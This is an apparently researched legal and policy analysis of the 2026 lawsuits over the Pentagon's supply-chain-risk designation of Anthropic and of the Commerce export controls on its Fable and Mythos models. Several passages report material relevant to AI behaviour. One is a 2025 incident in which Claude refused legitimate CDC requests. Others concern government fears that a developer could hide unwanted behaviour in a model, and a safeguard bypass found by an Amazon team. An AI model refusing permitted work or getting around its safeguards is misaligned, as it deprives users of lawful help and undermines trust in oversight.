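### Whether a quiet refusal would have ended the same way

The government's main answer was that it made the decision because Anthropic refused the terms. Its lawyers said that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had refused and said nothing publicly. They pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only when Anthropic would not give up its restrictions.

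Hegseth's ultimatum supports this answer better than Lin allowed. He threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the terms, and did not ask it to stop talking. He made the threat two days before Amodei's statement, though after weeks of press coverage.

Lin gave three main reasons for rejecting the government's account. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years while clearing and praising the company. Nobody there had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the disagreement. And the government's lawyers had told her that the real fear was a secret change to a future model, whatever the contract said. She concluded from this that Anthropic could not have avoided the government's action by signing on February 27.

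The last of these reasons is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, in which Hegseth offered such an escape. But the offer creates a worse problem for the government, because if a signature would have prevented the designation, officials can hardly have feared sabotage. A saboteur would sign and then sabotage the system anyway. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, made a similar point at the July 30 hearing. According to the legal journalist Roger Parloff, who followed the hearing for Lawfare, Mongan argued that the last thing a saboteur would do is take a principled public stand on usage restrictions (*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026).

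On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as hostile and the risk it posed as unacceptable. The government cited the continuing talks as proof that it was not punishing Anthropic for its speech, because officials who wanted to punish a critic would have ended them. Lin inferred instead that officials were negotiating privately while making a public example of the company, and would have been content to sign a deal once they had made that example.

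The email is very good evidence that Michael did not believe Anthropic would sabotage a weapons system, but weaker evidence that he wanted to punish speech. An official who had used the designation to get better contract terms, and cared little about press coverage, might have sent the same message. That would not be retaliation for speech, but it would still be a misuse of a law about sabotage and the kind of leverage that critics of pre-release review fear.

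Comparing Anthropic with another company cannot settle which explanation is right. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised its concerns, so there is no firm that refused quietly to compare it with. Lin could decide the case without such a comparison because the burden of proof had passed to the government. The government had to show that the refusal alone would have led to a ban across all agencies, a designation and a boycott, and she found that it had not shown this.

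Lin also considered what happened after the designation. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7 and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on April 17, and according to news reports, the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy the model. Lin asked why the government would seek such help from a suspected saboteur. The government's lawyers objected that these events came later and were outside the record. The events are weaker evidence of motive than the email, since other officials were involved and Mythos may have been too useful to turn away. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the government gave Lin no evidence that would explain the change.

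### Trust in a product that nobody can take apart

The government had a more serious security argument, which did not depend on Anthropic planning any harm. James Harlow, the Justice Department lawyer at the July hearing, contrasted a frontier model with a rifle. The military can take a rifle apart and check that the maker built it to specification, but a model is enormous and opaque, and its developer knows it far better than any customer does. The Pentagon also needs the newest models, and each new one gives the developer another chance to build in an undisclosed limit. So the Pentagon has to trust the developer, and it can judge whether to do so only from how the company behaves.

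On this view, officials may treat a company's public statements as evidence of its intentions without punishing it for making them. According to Parloff, Harlow conceded that loss of trust is not enough by itself and that the government needs "articulable facts" to justify it. Harlow said Michael's memo supplied those facts.

He also mentioned a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused some legitimate requests. A similar refusal in combat could get people killed. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a safeguard can interfere with lawful work, but nobody produced evidence that Anthropic intended it to.

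Hegseth publicly complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. A military can reasonably insist that no supplier be able to prevent a commander from carrying out a lawful order. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If they did propose that, his objection is understandable.

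The table sets the grounds in Michael's memo beside the support the government offered for them and Lin's replies.

| Ground in the memo | The government's support | Lin's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms limit the military more than the law does | Refusal to accept all lawful uses | The limits were open and long-standing, and the statute concerns covert acts |
| Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations | Michael's account of a meeting on December 4 | Anthropic sought no operational limit beyond its usage policy, and the meeting concerned exceptions to that |
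| Anthropic used the talks for publicity and was hostile in the press | Public statements by Amodei and others | The Constitution protects this speech |
| Anthropic questioned Claude's use in a military operation | An executive's remark to a contractor | Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection |

The public record does not contain the executive's exact question, which Harlow said was unsuitable for disclosure. It is therefore unclear whether the executive doubted that the operation was right or only that Claude could do the job. The government also cited an angry memo from Amodei to his staff, in which he accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying. The press published it on March 4, a day after the designation, and nothing in the record suggests that officials had seen it before they decided.

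The argument from opacity was also weak because it applies to every frontier developer. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart, and Lin found that this distrust rested on the company's questions, its stubbornness over terms and its public criticism. She did not accept that such conduct makes a supplier a potential adversary of the United States.

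The government's account of the danger also changed. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic employees said in sworn statements that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before it goes into use. In a declaration on March 17, Michael repeated the warning about a shutdown. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and by summer the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

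Lin counted this shift as evidence of pretext. Officials may instead have misunderstood the technology and corrected themselves when they learned more. Even so, they had imposed the penalty before asking the company how its product worked.

The remaining fear, that a model could be poisoned before delivery, is harder to dismiss because tests might not catch a behavior that a developer had deliberately hidden. But the government offered no evidence on this point and did not contest Anthropic's evidence that the testing was adequate. It asked the judge to defer to the Pentagon's expertise. Lin agreed that she owed deference on national security, but said it could not replace a specific reason to suspect this company. The fear also could not explain why the order covered agencies with no role in national security.

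The government also sought a more lenient legal test. Under a line of cases that began with Pickering v. Board of Education, courts weigh the speech of public employees and some contractors against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that the test did not apply because officials had gone beyond managing a contract when they barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private firms to shun it. She added that the government would lose even under that test. At the hearing, she asked about a hypothetical president who canceled the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized him, saying he could no longer trust them. Harlow said the lenient test would still apply and the outcome would depend on the facts.

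### Findings that do not depend on motive

Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic the due process that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. Due process protects a company when officials both damage its reputation and take away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for federal work. Except in an emergency, the government must give the company notice and a chance to reply before it acts. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only through the lawsuit.

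The government answered that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterward and that Section 3252 allows some secrecy. Lin found no emergency that justified delaying the hearing. Secrecy was also a weak justification, because the government had filed its entire record on the public docket. Lin relied in part on a ruling nine days earlier by the appeals court in Washington, which held that even a company labeled a "Chinese military company" was entitled to notice.

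Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, because it had stated its position openly and nobody had a specific reason to expect sabotage. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contains no discussion of alternatives. His six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the discussion that the law requires. An obvious alternative was to stop buying from Anthropic, and the company had offered to make that easy. The government replied that this would not keep Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Lin observed that Michael had not raised that concern in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules appear to address it.

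The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but the regulation had not changed. The government called these errors harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin thought Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

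She also found that the stated reasons looked like a pretext, because Hegseth announced the result before his staff had written the justification. The Supreme Court accepted in a 2022 immigration case that officials may have a preference before they study a question, but the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider.

Careless officials could have skipped the same steps without any grudge against Anthropic. So the findings on notice, authority and procedure could stand even if a higher court decided that the government acted because Anthropic refused terms, not because of its speech.

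### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic also claimed that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled for the government on that claim, holding that Anthropic's passing citations of several procurement laws did not show that the president clearly lacked authority for the order. The ruling does not stop a president from telling agencies to avoid a supplier for reasons unrelated to its speech.

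Anthropic also claimed that agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority, which federal law forbids. It won on this claim against the Pentagon and eight other agencies. It lost against five more, including the Commerce Department and NASA, because they had taken only interim steps and had made no final decision that it could challenge. Four other bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, had not taken part.

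Lin set the designation aside, permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the orders and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. She did not require anyone to buy from Anthropic. In July Harlow had told her that the Pentagon would finish winding down its use of the company's products by September 30, so Anthropic could lose the Pentagon as a customer despite winning the case.

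### How far one case reaches

The evidence of motive in this case is unusually good because Trump and Hegseth expressed their anger publicly and Michael complained about the press in an official memo. A more careful official would have written only about the contract terms, and Anthropic would then have had much less to show a judge. Cases with evidence like this are the most likely to end in a finding of retaliation. They are a poor guide to how often officials act from the same motive without leaving evidence, or how often they decide honestly.

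As of September, Anthropic was the only American company to have received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, so there are no similar cases to count. Judge Lin made no finding about the people who review models before release. Her judgment is good evidence that senior officials were willing to use a security power against a critic, but it concerns purchasing decisions made by a handful of officials over about a week.

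She decided on paper, too. The parties agreed that the written record was enough, so neither Hegseth nor Michael faced cross-examination at a trial.

### The appeal

The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on April 2, as Axios reported in *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). It did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction. Later that month, the Ninth Circuit agreed to pause the appeal until the parallel case in Washington ended, and told the government to file again within 21 days of that case's end.

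The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's October summary lists the April appeal as still open and mentions no other. That appeal may no longer matter much, because an appeal against a preliminary injunction usually becomes moot once the judge issues a permanent one. To overturn the August judgment, the government would have to appeal that as well, within 60 days. The hold has no clear end, since Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington on October 13 to rehear the parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which was still pending in November.

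## Why an appeals court upheld a designation on the same facts

Hegseth relied on two statutes when he designated Anthropic on March 3, and Congress has assigned disputes about them to different courts. Judge Lin could rule on Section 3252 and on the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online, but not on Section 4713. Anthropic challenged the Section 4713 designation in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). On September 25, four weeks after Lin's judgment, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 that the Pentagon had acted lawfully. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

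### What Section 4713 covers

Congress enacted Section 4713 in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets an agency head stop the agency from buying a supplier's information technology and stop contractors from using that supplier on the agency's work. The case depended on the definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, such a risk exists if anyone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product at almost any stage of its life, "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the way it works. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and its similar list ends with "subvert" instead of "manipulate".

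Only the D.C. Circuit can review such an exclusion, so its judges rely on the agency's written record, without a trial or factual findings from a district judge. A supplier has 60 days after notice to file a petition. If it loses, it can seek further review only from the full court or the Supreme Court.

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days later. In Washington, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation during the case and presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The court refused on April 8. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

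That order did not settle whether the designation was lawful. The judges expedited the case but still took until 200 days after Anthropic filed to rule. The same company, with much the same evidence, got quick relief from one court and none from the other, which should discourage anyone who relies on courts to limit officials' leverage.

### The majority's reading of the law

Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the law against hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier without ill intent could not be a supply-chain risk. Katsas answered with dictionary definitions, taking "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, recounts in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). By these definitions,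 a developer manipulates a model by training it, and denies its function whenever the trained model declines a task. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

As evidence of danger, Katsas cited how Anthropic builds Claude. The company trains it to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. Such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what a government user asked. Katsas also cited the executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.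 Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Press reports that the company put into the record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic said that it had no "back door" into a model the Pentagon was using. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". This is a better argument than the fear of sabotage, because it doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to mean harm. A commander could reasonably worry that a model with principles about political freedom will refuse instructions in the middle of an operation abroad.

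The argument has two weaknesses. First, Hegseth had asked only for a signature, which would not have changed Claude's training or stopped a saboteur. He may have expected Anthropic to supply a more compliant version once it had signed, but he designated the company for refusing the terms, not for how it trained its models. Second, all the leading developers train their models this way, so all of them could qualify as supply-chain risks under Katsas's definitions. The Pentagon would then choose among them based on which ones it trusted. Katsas and Rao seemed comfortable with that at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that they suggested the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were sufficient reasons.

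Katsas held that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on "assessments of national security". He also deferred on alternatives to the designation, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

#### Notice after the decision

Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Section 4713 ordinarily requires by declaring an urgent national security interest. Anthropic (2026) said in its opening brief that it received his determination on March 19, 16 days after it was dated. The company then replied, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that Anthropic filed a second petition against that refusal. The court combined the two cases.

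The refusal in June weakened Anthropic's argument. Katsas held that any error over notice was harmless because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could not show that an earlier challenge would have gone better. He rejected the constitutional claim, reasoning that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could hear the company afterward.

His reasoning about harm is weak. A hearing before a decision lets a supplier argue its case to an official who has not yet committed himself. Hegseth had announced the outcome before his staff wrote the justification, and by June his department was defending it in two courts. Hegseth's refusal to change course in June is poor evidence of what he would have done in February. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's timetable, which gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. The Pentagon could answer that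 it had to stop new purchases at once, while removing software already in use would have disrupted operations.

#### Speech or refusal

Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy about AI and that exclusion was a serious enough penalty to support a claim of retaliation, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. The law professor Eugene Volokh reproduced this part of the opinion in *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Reason, 2026).

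Katsas's argument, like the government's in California, relies mainly on the order of events. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of advocacy, kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks broke down. Katsas gave Hegseth's angry post little weight because such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official action is lawful. He added that the post was in any case about a supplier that would not accept the Pentagon's terms.

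This chronology is good evidence that officials did not mind Anthropic's general views on AI safety, but weaker evidence about its public criticism during the dispute, which was the speech Lin had concentrated on. Officials who had tolerated years of essays about regulation could still have resented a supplier for criticizing them publicly during a contract negotiation. A judge who finds that speech played no part has to account for Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons for seeing a greater risk. In the passage that Reason reproduces, Katsas discusses Hegseth's post but not the memo.

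### Henderson's dissent

Henderson read the same definition and reached the opposite result. Judges often interpret a general word in a list by the words around it. "Manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson concluded that it covers only conduct of the same kind. As CCIA quotes her, that means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also concluded from the legislative history that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors".

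She argued that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit on the use of its product would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation as soon as the Pentagon found the limit unreasonable. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress did not write the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

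The text gives some support to both readings. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which helps the majority, and a person can extract data without malice. But if declining a task is enough, it is hard to see why Congress mentioned sabotage at all, since the broad meaning of "manipulate" would already cover it. And "otherwise manipulate" suggests that the acts before it are examples of the manipulation Congress had in mind. Henderson's reading seems better, though the question is closer than her language implies. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also sides against the majority, arguing that Congress's words point to different threats from the ones the judges identified using dictionary definitions.

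Henderson thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether Hegseth had retaliated. Both judges who reached that question ruled for the government, so the 2-1 vote does not reflect a disagreement about retaliation. Henderson had also joined the April order, in which the judges described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

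### Where the two courts disagree

| Point | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on business with contractors | Section 4713 exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Record | A "slim" file that did not support the penalties | "Ample support" for the exclusion |
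| Definition of risk | Covert acts by an adversary | Control over a product by any person, whatever the motive |
| Less intrusive measures | No discussion of alternatives in the record | Hegseth could reasonably choose a clean break |
| Officials' statements | Direct evidence of a motive to punish speech | Rhetoric of little legal weight, mostly about the contract |
| Cause of the designation | Speech was a substantial reason | Refusal of a contract term |
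| Deference | No substitute for a specific reason to suspect this company | Greater on national security judgments |
| Notice | No emergency, so the hearing had to come first | A later hearing was enough |

Some of these differences come from the law. Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, which has a narrower definition than Section 4713. Under the majority's reading of Section 4713, a company that is open about its restrictions can be covered by that statute even if it falls outside Section 3252.

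Lin also reviewed more of the government's conduct than the D.C. Circuit did. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government's lawyers could not defend, was among the best evidence that he wanted to punish the company. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, a narrower step that an official could much more plausibly have taken for security reasons.

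But the First Amendment applies in both courts, and the rulings on it conflict. Lin found that speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, which shifted the burden of proof to the government. Katsas found no causal link, so the burden never shifted. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, with Michael's memo as the main justification for each, so it would be odd if he was retaliating under only one of the two statutes.

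The judges also disagreed about due process, because Lin saw no emergency and Katsas accepted the need for speed. Both statutes require much the same written finding on alternatives, so the judges' disagreement on that point comes from how closely each was willing to look. Lin expected evidence that someone had considered other measures, while Katsas accepted a sensible reason why Hegseth might have rejected them. CCIA notes that Lin dismissed the government's case as an "empty invocation of national security".

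Politics may account for part of the split. President Biden appointed Lin, while Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Katsas and Rao have leaned heavily toward national security concerns in the past. Politics does not explain the position of Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed.

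Neither ruling binds the other court, and the government can comply with both. Lin's judgment prevents a ban across all agencies and a boycott by contractors. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

### Whether a contract limit can be a security risk

In its petition for rehearing, the subject of Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. CCIA similarly calls the law, as the court now reads it, a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement".

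Neither critic is neutral. CCIA represents companies that sell technology to the government, and it joined one of 15 outside briefs on Anthropic's side. Dean Ball, Alan Rozenshtein, the Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined or filed others, according to the case docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. All four have also commented on the government's treatment of AI companies.

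Their warning is fairly sound for software. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a translation program under a license that forbids its use in interrogations, and updates the program every month. The company would fit Katsas's definition because it controls the design, has declined to allow one use, and could lead an official to fear that the next update will enforce the restriction. The official would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security, but a court would review that finding deferentially. A rifle maker with the same clause in its contract would be safer, because it cannot alter a rifle after delivery.

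"Virtually unchecked" is still an exaggeration. The secretary has to put his reasons in writing and defend them if challenged in court. Katsas cited tasks that Claude had refused and a dispute over a real operation, as well as a contract clause. An official with no such incidents to cite might lose.

The ruling on speech may be more useful to an official with a grudge. The Pentagon won because it had acted on a refusal rather than on criticism. An official who wanted to punish a critic could therefore demand a contract term that the critic was known to oppose, wait for the critic to refuse, and then designate it. The record does not suggest that Hegseth planned this, since he wanted the same "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Even so, the episode shows how an official can use a designation as a bargaining tool, and the majority found nothing unlawful in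 that.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government. He sees the supplier's power as the real problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepted that invoking national security must not end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. After the April order, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

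They are right that elected officials should command the military. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they have no say over Anthropic's chief executive, and a military that must bargain with a supplier during an operation has lost some control of it. The Pentagon is therefore entitled to insist on its terms and to buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses them. Anthropic accepted that and had offered to help with the switch. Congress is elected too, so respecting elected control also means asking whether Congress gave the secretary this power, which was the only question Henderson decided.

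A more practical defense of the designation, which the government also raised in California, is that canceling Anthropic's own agreement would not keep the company out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. But the Pentagon could have kept it out in other ways, such as by writing the exclusion into its contracts. The *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, pointed out that the department had invoked a rarely used law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

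A formal label can also do damage outside the Pentagon's own work. After the ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome listed steps contractors could take, including assessing whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation does not require a complete stop, but a contractor may find that simpler than separating its military and civilian work.

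### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic challenges the breadth of the definition and the majority's treatment of motive and notice. It argues that the majority found no sign of retaliation despite the Pentagon's own words, and that Hegseth justified skipping the notice in "a single conclusory sentence". It says this leaves an American company with "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".

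That comparison has a basis in the court's own precedent. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the State Department must ordinarily give a group with a presence in the United States notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a foreign terrorist organization. The department can delay the notice only if it shows a particular need. If the full court applies the same standard here, one sentence about urgency will be hard to defend.

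The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition. A week after Anthropic filed it, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The full court grants very few such requests, but Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably grant this one. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. These cases show that its judges are willing to overrule their colleagues in such disputes. They are weak evidence for a forecast, though, because the odds also depend on how many similar petitions the court turned down in the same years.

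When Morse wrote on November 20, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. The designation remains in force while the court considers the request, and granting a rehearing would not by itself suspend the exclusion. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading of the statute, it can set the exclusion aside without deciding why Hegseth acted. In that case, no appeals court will have endorsed Lin's finding of retaliation.

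## What happened when the government reviewed new models in 2026

The Pentagon's designations of Anthropic limit what the government and its contractors may buy. The Commerce Department used a different power on June 12, 2026, when it put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers lost access to Fable for almost three weeks. On June 26, OpenAI restricted the launch of its next model at the government's request. Over the summer, the administration finished its framework for reviewing later models but has refused to publish it. These episodes test the argument about leverage more directly than the court cases do, because they concern releases rather than purchases.

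### The order of June 12

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using the model's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers worked with the company before the launch and spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards.

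Within days of the launch, a team at Amazon found a way around them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the problem. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he described it to Bessent the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

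Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a timeline of Friday, June 12. Early that day, officials tried unsuccessfully for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

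According to Axios, the 90-minute deadline, now the best-known detail of the episode, was given by telephone about four hours before Anthropic received any legal order. Anthropic was free to refuse until the letter containing the order arrived, and it did refuse. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) instead describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with a Commerce directive.

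### How a rule about foreigners shut the models down for everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could still lawfully use both models.

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign citizens. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have been enough, because the rule also covered foreign citizens within the country, such as a Canadian customer in Ohio. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign employees could also have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

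Commerce regularly sends "is informed" letters to stop shipments of advanced chips to China, as Just Security explains, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model. Lutnick relied on both a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology and the rule about foreign military-intelligence users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for invoking the military-intelligence rule, though the firm's attorneys knew of no precedent for using it so broadly.

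Commerce also departed from its own past advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, its export bureau said that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. The House passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked that power. The export-control specialist Chris McGuire noted on ChinaTalk that the administration was already declining to enforce a Biden-era rule on the export of AI models. Without that rule, officials had to rely on a more general one.

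One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. The company, which had built a product on Fable and has employees in Canada, said the order was eroding its ability to survive. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon within a week of receiving its first designation letter, but this time a spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Anthropic may have believed the dispute was a misunderstanding, as it said at the time, or it may have judged that expressing gratitude would get its product back sooner than a lawsuit.

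### Whether the danger was real

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

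Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. By its account, the demonstration revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. It added that withdrawing every model with this kind of weakness would halt new releases across the industry.

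A worldwide shutdown is a reasonable response to a universal bypass, which would open up most of a model's hacking abilities to anyone who knew it. It looks excessive for a narrow bypass that gets some help with a particular kind of task but exposes nothing new. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow bypasses were unavoidable and that universal ones would probably be found eventually.

Officials could not easily tell which they were facing. Anthropic itself had been warning since April about what Mythos could do, and Fable's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Once a company as credible as Amazon reported that the safeguards had failed, waiting for proof risked an attack on a bank or a hospital, while acting too soon risked a few weeks of a company's sales. That is a good argument for a short suspension, and it explains why Christakis and some of the administration's critics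 accept that the concern may have been genuine.

It became a weaker argument for keeping the model off the market once there had been time to run tests. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and concluded that Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". She had no access to any classified information the government had, but Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 can be checked without it, because anyone who had the demonstration could give GPT-5.5 the same task. If GPT-5.5 did as well as Anthropic says, the bypass added little to the danger the public already faced.

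The government also had a chance to object before the launch. CEPA describes Fable as a model that officials had "reviewed and cleared". "Cleared" is probably too strong, since there was no approval process, but officials had at least seen the model, so by June 12 they already knew its general abilities, though the bypass was new to them.

### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The company described them as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model, but Fable stayed off the market.

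Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, according to DW. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

The order in which the models returned makes sense if officials were worried about security. The people who defend power grids and banks got the stronger model first, and the public had to wait for the version whose safeguards were in dispute. The restriction also narrowed after 14 days and ended after 18, which makes sense if officials were learning more about the danger.

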